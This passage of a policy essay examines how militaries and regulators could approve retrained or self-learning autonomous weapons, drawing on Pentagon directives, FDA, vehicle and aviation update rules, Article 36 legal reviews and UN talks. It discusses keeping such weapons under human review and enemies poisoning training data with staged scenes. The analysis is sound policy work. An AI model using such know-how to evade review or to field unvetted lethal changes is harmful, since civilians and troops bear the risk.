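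In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The revised targeting doctrine includes a similar argument, that faster warfare and enemy advances in AI may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. This fairly describes the emphasis, but the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents security and reliability as part of the purpose. Intelligence and defence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including methods for sustaining them. Such methods could supply the measure of change that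 the 2023 directive lacks.

Speed matters more for some updates than for others. In the earlier example with the tyre-covered tanks, each day without a corrected model led to 30 extra missed tanks, so a two-month review would lead to about 1,800. How long a senior review takes isn't public, but almost any plausible length would be too long for such a correction. Delay does less harm when the update adds a new target class. While officials consider whether a munition should attack radars, it remains as good as before against tanks, and the force only waits longer for the new capability. The senior review also probably hasn't caused much delay so far, because there is little evidence that any weapon has gone through it. The slow steps may well be testing, purchasing and security approvals.

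A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, sent the defense secretary six questions about the planned update. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then stop letting US forces use their bases or airspace. Adversaries who understood this would have a reason to provoke such an accident by manipulating weapons that the United States had fielded too hastily. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

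Gallego's letter objects to changes that the department might make, and the memorandum doesn't order it to abolish the senior review. None of his questions deals specifically with updates to weapons already in service, but his point about manipulation applies especially to them, because a military that rushes its checks is more likely to train on scenes the enemy has staged. Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation for autonomous weapons, had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. It would be reasonable to ask the same about each major retraining.

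A separate Pentagon memo suggests what a faster policy could look like. Defense Secretary Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it prohibits the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and officials can grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy.

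The order doesn't amend Directive 3000.09, and many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from the senior review. The 2023 directive requires a review when a version of a weapon falls outside its approval, even if nobody has shown that the version is more dangerous. If the department applied the counter-drone test to modified autonomous weapons, somebody would first have to identify a new risk, which can be difficult for a learned model before testing. But time-limited approvals could be useful for retrained models, since they would expire before many small changes had added up.

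The Pentagon is setting up a US Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November calls for it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones she reports don't include a new version of the directive. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the officials setting it up plan to discuss acquisition powers with Congress. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command starts developing or modifying its own weapons, the department will have to add it to that list or decide which existing service submits them.

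## Approving an update process in advance

If three senior officials had to review every retrained version, some versions would be out of date before the review was finished. The officials could instead approve in advance how engineers gather and label data, how testers check each version, and which changes the approval does not cover. A version within those limits could then go to the troops without further approval from the officials.

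### Gregory Allen's proposal

In 2022, while the Pentagon was preparing to revise its 2012 directive, Allen asked in his article for CSIS whether an autonomous weapon would have to repeat the full senior review each time its model was retrained. By his account, no Pentagon organisation had yet attempted the review, and he feared that requiring it for every update would make an already daunting process impossible. He proposed that the officials judge how new training data would be produced and how each update would be tested to see if it was robust and reliable enough, and that they list the new features that would require another review.

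That list would not catch a retrained model that has started to mistake ambulances for tanks, because the model has gained no new feature. Only the test procedures could keep it from reaching the troops. Approving the data process adds another safeguard. If officials approved a process in which people check every label against a thermal image, and a hurried team later skips the check, the permission does not cover the new version, even if it scores well.

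The 2023 directive's test for substantial change may already allow Allen's proposal, although he thought it would require a change in policy. If officials wrote an update process into the original approval, they could argue that the approval covers every version the process produces. No public decision shows whether they have done so, and each change would still have to be tested.

### Plans for changing medical devices

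The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a developed system for approving update processes in advance for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's current guidance, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022, but the guidance is only advisory.

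Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, which the current one replaced, manufacturers should set the pass marks for tests in advance. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, so a model that has learned patterns peculiar to three hospitals must also pass at a fourth. For a weapon, the equivalent might be testing on pictures from a sector of the front that supplied no training pictures.

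The 2024 edition also deals with small changes that add up. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer has to compare the new device with the older one as it was before those changes. The Pentagon's directive also uses the approved weapon as the baseline.

Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that changes outside the plan can still require a new application. A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) says the agency wants manufacturers to limit how far automatic updates can go and to state how often they expect them. Brown and Szewczyk add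 that updates may also be local, so two hospitals could end up with different versions of the same product.

This comes close to permitting on-board learning, although an automatic update may also come from a central server. When the guidance appeared in 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. The guidance therefore shows how a regulator might write limits for a product that keeps learning, but not whether those limits work.

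### Cars and aircraft

Allen compared his proposal to how the car industry handles software updates. The main international rule for these updates is UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates (UN, 2021).

A carmaker needs approval both for its system for managing updates and for the type of vehicle. Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company, describes the first approval in a set of slides. The carmaker submits documents about its update system with a declaration of compliance, then demonstrates compliance to the approval authority. The certificate lasts at most three years before it needs an extension.

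According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, the carmaker must assess whether each later update affects the existing type approval or requires an extension of it. Vehicles carry an identifier for the software relevant to the type approval, and the carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions it refers to.

The company that wrote the update is the first to judge whether the authority needs to see it. If weapon updates were approved the same way, a supplier could decide that its own retrained recogniser needed no review. Because the certificate expires, the authority can at least regularly review the company's past decisions.

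Regulation 156 applies to updates made over the air or by cable in a workshop, but it is poorly suited to a car that changes its own weights while driving. Each car would soon have different weights, and the carmaker would have to record them all to know what its identifier referred to. The regulation probably doesn't forbid such a car outright, but its record-keeping depends on someone having numbered each version.

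The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works together with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation.

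The framework covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning uses training data without labels. It doesn't have to happen in flight, because engineers can train the model on the ground and then freeze it. The agency's summary of the proposal doesn't mention learning in operation, so an aircraft maker could not take it as permission for a model that changes between take-off and landing.

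| Regime | What the regulator approves | What leads to a new approval | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | The device, with a plan for specified changes | A significant change outside the plan | A plan may cover automatic changes within stated limits |
| UN Regulation 156, vehicles | The maker's update system, for up to three years, and the vehicle type | An update that affects the type approval | No clear provision, and a poor fit with the version records |
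| EASA, aviation (proposed) | Evidence that the AI is trustworthy | Probably a matter for the later rules on each field | No mention in the agency's summary |

The medical plans are the best template for weapons because they cover the changed model itself and set in advance the scores it must reach. But unlike a tumour, an enemy may change its appearance in response to a software update.

### A sample permission

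The terms below are invented for illustration. They apply to the loitering munition from the earlier examples, which the senior officials approved to attack tanks on temperate farmland.

| Term | Illustrative permission |
|---|---|
| Target classes | Tanks only |
| Training data | Footage from the force's own drones. A thermal image or a picture of the wreck must support each "tank" label |
| Minimum test set | 3,000 different objects, none of them in the training data, including 600 ambulances, buses and other protected objects. Half come from sectors that supplied no training pictures |
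| Maximum regression rate | 1 percent, measured against the version the senior officials approved. A new version passes with at most 20 regressions among the 3,000 objects and none among the 600 protected ones |
| Approver | Colonel A. Example, head of the test unit, who signs for each version. Nobody at the supplier may sign |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or after 26 versions if that comes sooner |
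| Outside the permission | A new target class, sensor or type of terrain, and any learning in flight |

The limit is 20 regressions rather than 30, which is 1 percent of 3,000, because a test is only a sample. A version whose true regression rate was exactly 1 percent would pass slightly more than half the time if the limit were 30, but less than 4 percent of the time with a limit of 20. A version that passes therefore very probably has a true rate below the maximum.

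The rule for protected objects is even stricter, because a version fails if it regresses on any of the 600 tested. If it has no regressions, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true regression rate on protected objects is below about 0.5 percent. The rule will also reject some good versions. A version that regressed on only 1 protected object in 1,000 would fail 45 percent of the time, because the chance of 600 results without a regression is $0.999^{600} \approx 0.55$.

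Colonel Example would also want evidence that the new version fixes what it was meant to fix. A limit on regressions doesn't ensure this, since a copy of the old model would have no regressions and would pass.

### When the enemy does something new

The permission covers training on more pictures of tanks and improving recognition of known disguises, but not adding a thermal camera, even if nothing else can find tanks hidden under tyres. The enemy's choice of disguise determines which update the force needs, and that update may not be on the approved list. An enemy who has seen the list can deliberately choose a disguise that requires an unapproved update.

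Suppose an update takes $T$ days to make and test, and a fraction $q$ of updates falls outside the permission and waits another $S$ days for a senior review. The average delay is

$$T + qS$$

Suppose again that the senior review takes two months, so $S = 60$, with $T = 3$ and $q = 0.2$. The average delay is then 15 days, against 63 if every version needed the review. At 30 extra missed tanks a day, the force would miss 450 extra tanks per disguise instead of 1,890. But 12 of the 15 days come from the one update in five that the permission didn't cover. Halving $q$ would cut the average by six days, while training the model in one day instead of three would cut it by two. If the enemy learned the limits and always chose a disguise beyond them, $q$ would be 1 and the average would return to 63 days.

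The officials can reduce $q$ by wording the permission in terms of purpose, for example "any update that helps the munition recognise approved tanks", but they would then be approving methods nobody had thought of when they signed. As a compromise, they can let the named approver release an unlisted correction for two weeks while the senior officials consider it, but only on drones whose operators confirm each target.

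The test set also goes out of date. If it has no pictures of farm trailers with tyres on them, testers can't see that a new version attacks such trailers. So the permission also has to require testers to add pictures after each new disguise appears, including pictures of harmless objects that resemble it. This takes time, but much less than a senior review.

### Changes that the test scores miss

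Suppose the recogniser reports a tank whenever its score is above 0.5. For a certain group of tanks, the old version gave a score of 0.9 and the new one gives 0.75. Both versions report a tank, so the test finds no regressions and the colonel approves the update. But another munition in the fleet ignores any report with a score below 0.8, so after the update it no longer attacks those tanks.

An extra line in the permission could prevent this failure by requiring engineers to keep the score scale and the meaning of every message the same. Joint trials with the partner versions now in service would also be wise. Even then, six suppliers with six permissions could each stay within their own limits while the fleet as a whole comes to behave in a way that no official has examined. Someone would need authority over the combination, including the power to hold back an update that passed all its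 own tests. None of the three civilian regimes offers an obvious model for this, since each starts from a single product or manufacturer.

### The cost of waiting

The best argument for advance approval is that slow approval leaves known faults uncorrected for longer. For example, testers might find that a munition mistakes ambulances for tanks at dusk, and engineers might correct the fault in three days. If approval then takes two months, the force can either keep using a weapon it knows to be dangerous or ground it. Grounding it protects ambulances from this munition, but troops may use artillery instead, which could be worse for everyone nearby.

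New versions also bring unknown faults, and two months of review might find some of them. That doesn't seem a good reason to delay the ambulance correction, because the old fault is certain and the permission already limits how much else may change. The argument for not waiting is much weaker when an update only adds a new target class.

### The counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon adopted part of this reasoning for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires the officials who approve these weapons to treat delay as an operational risk. According to the department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services must rely on an earlier safety review of a weapon if its configuration and intended use are the same, except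 after a "material change" that makes it dangerous in a new way.

The memorandum makes an old approval last longer and extends its use to other services. It does not approve updates in advance, because it sets no limits within which a weapon may change. If another service has already cleared a component or configuration, officials must use its documents to speed up their own decision, ExecutiveGov reports. JIATF-401, a Pentagon task force for counter-drone work, will keep the technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all such reviews, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

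Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The changes Vincent describes remove references to a deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. None of these changes concerns safety reviews, so the rule against repeating those reviews appears unchanged.

The announcement doesn't define "material change" or mention retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining counts as one. The ban on repeat reviews also applies only to the same configuration, and engineers who keep careful records would normally treat a new software version as a new configuration. On that reading, the ban doesn't cover a gun with a retrained recogniser. But then a gun whose developers retrain it every week would hardly ever benefit from the rule, which can't be what a memorandum about speed was meant to achieve.

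If new weights alone don't make a new configuration, the need for a safety review depends on whether they create a new risk, such as a greater chance that a gun at an air base will fire at a light aircraft or a rescue helicopter. Someone therefore has to test the new version before deciding that it needs no review. Running the old and new versions on a few thousand recordings of aircraft and birds would find the larger changes in an afternoon. It would be reasonable to treat retraining as material when it makes the gun worse at recognizing aircraft, or when the gun moves to a place with different air traffic. An Army test in the Arizona desert is weak evidence of how the gun will handle gulls at a naval base, even if both services record the same use case.

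The memorandum's procedures favor approving requests. An official who refuses one must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and if he hasn't decided within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The announcement describes no similar duty to explain an approval. An official who can't tell whether a recent retraining was material will therefore find it easier to decide that it wasn't.

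## Legal review and national positions on weapons that learn

The senior review determines whether the Pentagon may develop and field an autonomous weapon. In a separate legal review, military lawyers assess whether troops could use the weapon without breaking international law. The legal review covers rifles and shells as well as drones, and it applies to semi-autonomous weapons that need no senior review. When a weapon's model changes, the lawyers have to decide whether their earlier conclusion still holds.

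### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct these reviews. The treaty doesn't specify a method or a reviewer, so a state can assign the work to a standing committee, a defence official, or a commander with a legal adviser. States usually keep the results secret.

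A reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts that kind of weapon. If none does, general rules apply, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. Reviewers used to leave most of the law on choosing targets to commanders, who know the situation at the time of an attack. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice, so the reviewer also has to assess whether it can distinguish a tank from an ambulance reliably enough. No rule sets how reliable it must be. Some lawyers would accept software that does as well as a trained operator, and others think machines should meet a higher standard.

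Legal reviews often end in conditional approval. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

That checklist comes from tests of one version of the software, and retraining can make it out of date. The British barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers puts the general point simply: with a rifle or a shell, the weapon that went to war was the weapon the lawyers had assessed. (The chambers advises arms manufacturers and gains from more reviews, but the point is hard to dispute.)

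A state that buys a weapon has to do its own legal review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's conclusion. The same presumably applies to an update that makes the weapon legally new. If Britain and Ukraine flew the same drone, each would have to assess such an update for itself, although they could share test results.

### The American rules on modified weapons

The United States is not a party to the protocol and has stated that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and did so before the protocol existed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, sees a further legal basis for reviews in the Geneva Conventions, whose parties promise to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan agrees that this promise requires a review before fielding,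 though a narrower one than Article 36 does.

The main American rule is Directive 2311.01, which governs the Pentagon's law-of-war programme. It requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute article by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough. Reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. They may also recommend training or rules of engagement.

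Army Regulation 27-53 is more specific about weapons already in service. If soldiers modify one in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion no longer applies. The National Security Law Division, an office under the Army's most senior lawyer, must review the weapon again.

This test avoids the argument over whether a model's weights are part of the "system algorithms", because it depends on the weapon's intended use and effects. If developers retrain a munition to recognise tanks covered in tyres, its intended use stays the same. If it only hits more tanks, its effects are arguably the same in kind. But the new version may also have started to mistake ambulances for tanks, so the lawyers, like officials applying the counter-drone memorandum, need test results before they can decide whether to review it again.

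### McKee and Colclough's proposals

McKee and Colclough regard the Army's central office as a single point of failure that couldn't keep up with battlefield changes like those in Ukraine, and they propose three reforms.

Lawyers serving with units could do preliminary reviews, and senior lawyers would give final approval as the weapon matured. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer might draft a review while troops experimented with a new drone, and the central office would complete it after the Army bought the drone. During combat, the Army could delegate more approvals to lower levels.

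The Army could also give some categories of review to the commander and legal staff of a theatre, such as Europe. In one variant, the central office reviews a base system, and the theatre's lawyers check that each modification still complies with the law of war. This variant fits retraining best because the base review could specify the tests each version must pass, much like an update process approved in advance, and lawyers close to the fighting could check the results within a day or two.

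Their remaining idea is a board at the central office with the authority to set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, helped by software that screens incoming requests. Fast-tracking alone would speed up urgent requests but wouldn't reduce the backlog. Suppose the office receives 12 requests a week and completes 10. After 26 weeks, 52 are waiting, and a new one waits about five weeks. If the board fast-tracks three urgent requests a week, those get quick answers, but the office can complete only seven of the other nine, and a routine request arriving at week 26 waits more than seven weeks. If the theatres instead handle four of the 12 weekly requests, the office receives eight, still completes 10, and clears the backlog in another 26 weeks.

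Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge for delegated reviews of AI on the battlefield, or be able to reach experts who have it. A brigade lawyer reading a test report, for example, would probably not notice that 300 of the "tanks" in the training data were inflatable copies. McKee and Colclough also want a stricter definition of a substantial modification. They ask when retraining on new enemy tactics should lead to a new review, but leave the answer to the Army.

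### When an earlier review stops being valid

Buchan argues that a weapon becomes new again when it undergoes a "material change". A state would need a new review if it modified software that passively defends its own networks so that the software could pursue attackers into theirs, but not if it made a drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects the view, held by some states and scholars, that lawyers must review AI weapons continuously throughout their lives. A change in the law can also require a new review, so a future treaty on autonomous weapons might oblige its parties to reassess unmodified weapons.

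Retraining falls between his examples, and he offers no test for it beyond judging each case on its facts. For a weapon that learns in use, his approach relies mostly on the review before fielding. Technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse approval.

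Other scholars favour periodic reviews after deployment, an approach designed for weapons that learn in place. Its main difficulty is that Article 36 is preventive. If lawyers examine what a weapon has learned only after it has used that learning in combat, the review comes too late. Each review therefore has to cover everything the weapon might learn before the next one. Let $B(w)$ be the set of attacks a weapon with weights $w$ might carry out, and $L$ the set of lawful ones. At each review, the lawyers need good grounds to believe that

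$$B(w) \subseteq L \quad \text{for every } w \text{ the weapon could reach before the next review}$$

Testers can't check every such $w$. An hour's flight provides about 560 batches of pictures to learn from. Even if each batch could move the weights in only one of two directions, there would be $2^{560}$ possible sequences of updates, a number with 169 digits. The lawyers therefore need a limit on learning that holds whatever pictures the weapon learns from.

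One proposal would require a new legal review when a weapon's learning creates a new kind of risk to civilians or increases an existing one. Getting better at a fixed task without raising the risk of unlawful harm would count as optimisation rather than modification, and would need no new review. This distinction works reasonably well for a gun that learns how far ahead of a moving vehicle to aim, as long as it can't learn to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed. It works less well for a target recogniser, because the same learning step can make it better at finding tanks and more likely to mistake ambulances for them. To detect the added mistakes, the weapon would already need to be able to identify ambulances correctly.

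Review also becomes harder as the number of weapons grows. If 500 reusable drones keep what they learn, there will soon be 500 different models, and reviewers who examine 20 of them will learn little about the rest. The force could pool the drones' data, train one new model and test that, but it would then be retraining between missions rather than relying on on-board learning. A loitering munition cannot be reviewed again after launch, so the review before launch must cover the whole flight.

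### New knowledge about an unchanged weapon

A weapon can also turn out to be unsafe when nobody has changed it. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), published by the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, gives a hypothetical example. Autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on the local clothing, seen from a certain angle, causes the model to misidentify the wearer. Testers had checked the region's usual clothes but missed that angle. The model's weights haven't changed since approval, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification wouldn't apply.

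Kwik proposes that states treat every legal approval as provisional, collect data from deployments and revise the approval when they learn something relevant. Existing rules differ on when to review a weapon again. The British defence ministry does so after any change in the weapon's use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Belgium comes closest to Kwik's proposal, because it requires a new evaluation when relevant information emerges after its legal commission has dealt with a case.

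He doesn't expect a response from a formal review within the month his example covers, so commanders have to act in the meantime. They might ground the drone, fly it only where they have found no local civilians, or use it only in defence. Checking only that nobody nearby wore the distinctive clothes would be risky, because the reports at that point show who is being hit but not why.

Each commander may see only one mistake, which looks like bad luck. Suppose ten platoons fly the drone, and a sound model would make an average of 0.2 such mistakes per platoon per month. A given platoon would then have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one in a month. But if the ten platoons see eight mistakes between them in a month, a sound model would have produced two on average, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 900. Someone who collects the reports has good reason to suspect a fault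 that no platoon could establish alone.

Kwik acknowledges that these measures require people, time and reconnaissance aircraft that commanders may want elsewhere, and he presents them as best practice rather than existing law. He also suggests that weapons record their sensor inputs and their responses.

| Approach | What leads to a new review | Who responds | A weapon that changes during a mission |
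|---|---|---|---|
| Buchan | A material change in the weapon, or a change in the state's legal obligations | Anyone with the legal expertise, advised by technical experts | The reviewer has to impose limits before use, or refuse approval |
| Periodic review | A scheduled date, or learning that creates or increases a risk to civilians | Legal reviewers and engineers, perhaps alerted by the weapon's own software | Acceptable only if the earlier review covered everything it could learn |
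| Kwik | New knowledge, as well as changes in the weapon or its surroundings | Legal reviewers, with commanders restricting use in the meantime | A new review is too slow, but commanders can act before the next attack |

The three approaches could work together. A force could use Buchan's test to identify which retrained versions need legal review, and Kwik's reporting system to find faults that testing missed. None of the three would have a lawyer review a change that a weapon learns a few seconds before it attacks.

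### China, the Political Declaration and the Red Cross

China's position explicitly mentions learning. In a working paper for UN talks in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable ones have five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and are capable of "evolution", meaning they learn by interacting with their environment and expand their functions beyond what people expect.

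On the usual reading, China's 2022 paper treats a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five listed characteristics, which is much narrower than a ban on on-board learning. A munition that learned in flight but had a working recall signal would therefore be acceptable, however much it learned. Learning to recognise tyre-covered tanks also may not count as evolution, one of the five characteristics, if the designers expected it. The paper appears to remain China's fullest public statement on the subject.

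The United States took a different approach in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023 and endorsed by more than 50 states by the end of 2024. Under the declaration, states should use monitoring or similar processes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in military AI that is self-learning or continuously updated. The clause thus allows for learning systems and also covers frequent retraining. It doesn't define a critical safety feature, so a state could monitor whether a drone still obeys an order to abort without checking whether it misidentifies ambulances.

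The declaration isn't legally binding. According to Buchan, an Article 36 reviewer doesn't have to assess a weapon against principles for responsible military AI. It is also unclear how much weight the Trump administration gives the declaration, which it inherited.

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It repeated the substance of this call in November 2026, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, and asked states to restrict all other autonomous weapons. A munition that rewrites its own target recogniser would probably count as unpredictable, but an adaptive flight controller with a proof of stability probably wouldn't, at least while the proof's assumptions held.

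### The UN talks in late 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The version dated 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a clause under which states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

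How much the clause covers depends on what counts as a mission parameter. The text doesn't define the term, but the preceding clause mentions types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. Suppose a munition ordered to attack tanks learns in flight to classify farm trailers as tanks. On a narrow reading, it has changed no parameter, because its orders still specify tanks. On a broader reading, it has changed the type of target it attacks, which is what the clause is meant to prevent. The broader reading makes more sense, because under the narrow one a weapon could come to attack almost anything as long as the label stayed the same.

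Retraining at a base falls under a different provision, which says states should review any modification that significantly changes a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft also prohibits the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. This prohibition could cover some learning weapons even if the clause on mission parameters didn't.

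The meetings page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two texts newer than the December draft, a version of 5 June 2026 and a final report from the session that ended in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report significantly watered down and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. The loss of design and development matters for learning weapons because engineers have to build in any limit on learning well before use. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the machine-learning clause among the deletions, which is weak evidence that it survived.

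States might interpret a clause differently even if it survives. In a statement transcribed by the UN, Türkiye said that the text's references to human control and judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control in every phase of use. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding agreement.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether to make it legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, WFTV). In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations,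 according to the ICRC. As of the end of 2026, no treaty specifically bans or permits weapons that learn in use, and legal review under existing law is the main check on them.

### Ban or limits

Supporters of a ban on learning in targeting functions can cite the lack of any review between learning and attack, and the risks of model collapse and enemy deception. A ban would appear to sacrifice little military capability immediately, since no fielded weapon has been confirmed to learn this way.

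Freezing a model might become a greater disadvantage in the future. Kwik notes that a frozen model is less able to adapt to a changing opponent, and compares weapons that learn in use to spam filters, which keep up with new tricks. But unlike a spam filter, whose users can mark its mistakes, a munition under jamming usually has nobody to correct it.

Supporters of allowing such learning within limits argue that the law of war concerns what a weapon does, whatever technique its software uses, and that it requires reasonable judgement rather than certainty. A ban would also prevent a weapon from learning to recognise the ambulances used in a region new to it. Some lawyers therefore distinguish learning that makes a weapon more careful from learning that loosens the constraints its designers set.

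Engineers can build part of that distinction into the weapon. Suppose it carries both the frozen model that the lawyers reviewed, with weights $w_0$, and a copy that learns in flight, with weights $w_t$. It attacks only if

$$\min\big(f(x; w_0),\, f(x; w_t)\big) > 0.8$$

The learning copy can block an attack but can't add one, because the weapon attacks only objects that also pass the frozen model's test. In the earlier farm trailer example, the learning copy's score rises to 0.81, but the frozen model's score stays at 0.6, so the drone doesn't attack.

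A veto can still do harm. If the copy wrongly rejects a tank, the munition flies on and may attack a bus that the frozen model mistakes for a tank. Without the veto, the munition would have been used on the real tank. The veto also can't help with a new disguise, which matters more to commanders. If the frozen model scores tyre-covered tanks at 0.4, the weapon will never attack them, whatever the copy learns.

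The kind of learning that is easiest to defend legally therefore does little to solve the problem that makes forces want it. On present evidence, there is a good case for prohibiting weapons from learning new targets in flight unless an operator confirms each one. The case for banning vetoes or adaptive flight control is much weaker, and a rule against all "real-time machine learning" would ban both. Compliance with either rule would be hard to verify because a supplier can install learning code in an ordinary update. Inspectors could compare a reusable drone's weights before and after a flight, but they would need its owner's permission.
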